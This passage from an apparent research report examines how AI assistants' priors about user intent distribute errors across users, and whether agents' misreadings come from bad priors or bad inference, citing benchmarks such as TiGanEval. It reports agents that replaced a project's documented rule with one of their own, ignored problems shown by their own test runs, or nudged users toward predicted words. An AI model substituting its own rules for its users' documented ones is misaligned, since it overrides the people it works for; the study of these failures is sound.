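A prior can be well calibrated across users and still suit some of them badly. In the shared computer example, suppose that nine users in ten have the student's habits and one in ten has the photographer's. The 90–10 mixture then gives Photos a probability of 16%, which is exactly how often users as a whole save there, but nearly all of the error falls on the people with the photographer's habits.

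### Who bears the errors

Any prior learned from a whole population should behave as it does in the photographer example. Direct evidence about people with unusual goals is scarce, because studies usually report averages over all users or tasks. Arnold and colleagues' caption experiment provides some. People who saw suggestions wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system had not predicted. Some may have settled for a predicted word instead of the one they would otherwise have chosen.

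In the helper-action model, people refuse an offer unless it suits their goal, so a bad prior leads to mispredictions but never changes what people do. If people instead shift towards what the assistant expects, the assistant will record fewer mispredictions but serve them less well. It will also learn from misleading data, since each accepted suggestion makes the predicted word look more popular than it is.

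Missing rules probably have a similar effect. In *AM-Bench*, agents that didn't know about a rule did the job as if it did not exist. That is fine for people who have no such rule, but anyone with an unusual restriction has to remember to state it, and may not realise that they need to.

The existing data could also underrepresent people whom assistants often misread. Tang et al. and Baumann et al. both relied on developers who chose to make their sessions public and were probably early adopters. Developers whom coding agents kept misunderstanding may have stopped using the agents and left few sessions to study.

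### A bad prior or bad inference?

When an agent misreads someone, it may have started with the wrong expectations or drawn the wrong conclusion from what it saw. It is rarely possible to tell which from real sessions. Tang and colleagues linked 44% of misread intentions to incomplete instructions, where the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, a developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages. Mistakes like this seem to come from a bad prior. But across all types of episode, 27% of cases had no cause that could be identified from the log, and the language model that assigned the causes matched human experts only 72% of the time.

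Liu and colleagues designed TiGanEval, a test of 64 software and research tasks in which the simulated user knows only some of the requirements, or is wrong about them. The agent can in principle infer all of them from the project's files and records or by running experiments. With complete instructions, eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, met every requirement in 61% to 83% of tasks. With partial instructions, they did so in only 3% to 28%. Even after four attempts, with the user reporting a problem after each failure, they did so in only 23% to 63%.

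To find out why, Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures, some of them by weaker models, and attributed 72 to misuse of the evidence. In 21 cases, the agent clearly failed to use evidence, because its own test run had shown the problem and it did nothing about it. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and in ten it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. These 35 cases are harder to interpret, because an agent with a very strong prior would also stick to its own idea despite contrary evidence.

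A wrong conclusion alone doesn't show whether an agent had a bad prior or misread the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence and the conclusion reflects only their product. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and a file in the project favors the true one by a factor of three. An agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the true meaning and reads the file correctly ends up at 3 to 1 against. So does an agent that starts with even odds but takes the file to favor the false meaning by the same factor.

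For the same reason, these success rates can't be converted into a KL divergence. The conversion would require the probability an agent assigned to each possible meaning before it saw any evidence, and how often real people intend each one. The tests of incomplete instructions record neither, and the researchers chose what to leave out of the instructions. An agent can also succeed for reasons unrelated to reading people. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models solved vague problems because they had seen the original versions in training, and the results would look the same if those models had a good prior instead.

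A better test would measure the agent's probabilities at the start, which would be fairly easy with a program like AssistanceZero that already predicts the goal separately. Researchers could also add evidence and see which way the probabilities move. In the example, a second independent file of the same strength would bring the agent with the bad prior to even odds, while the agent that reads files backwards would move to 9 to 1 against.
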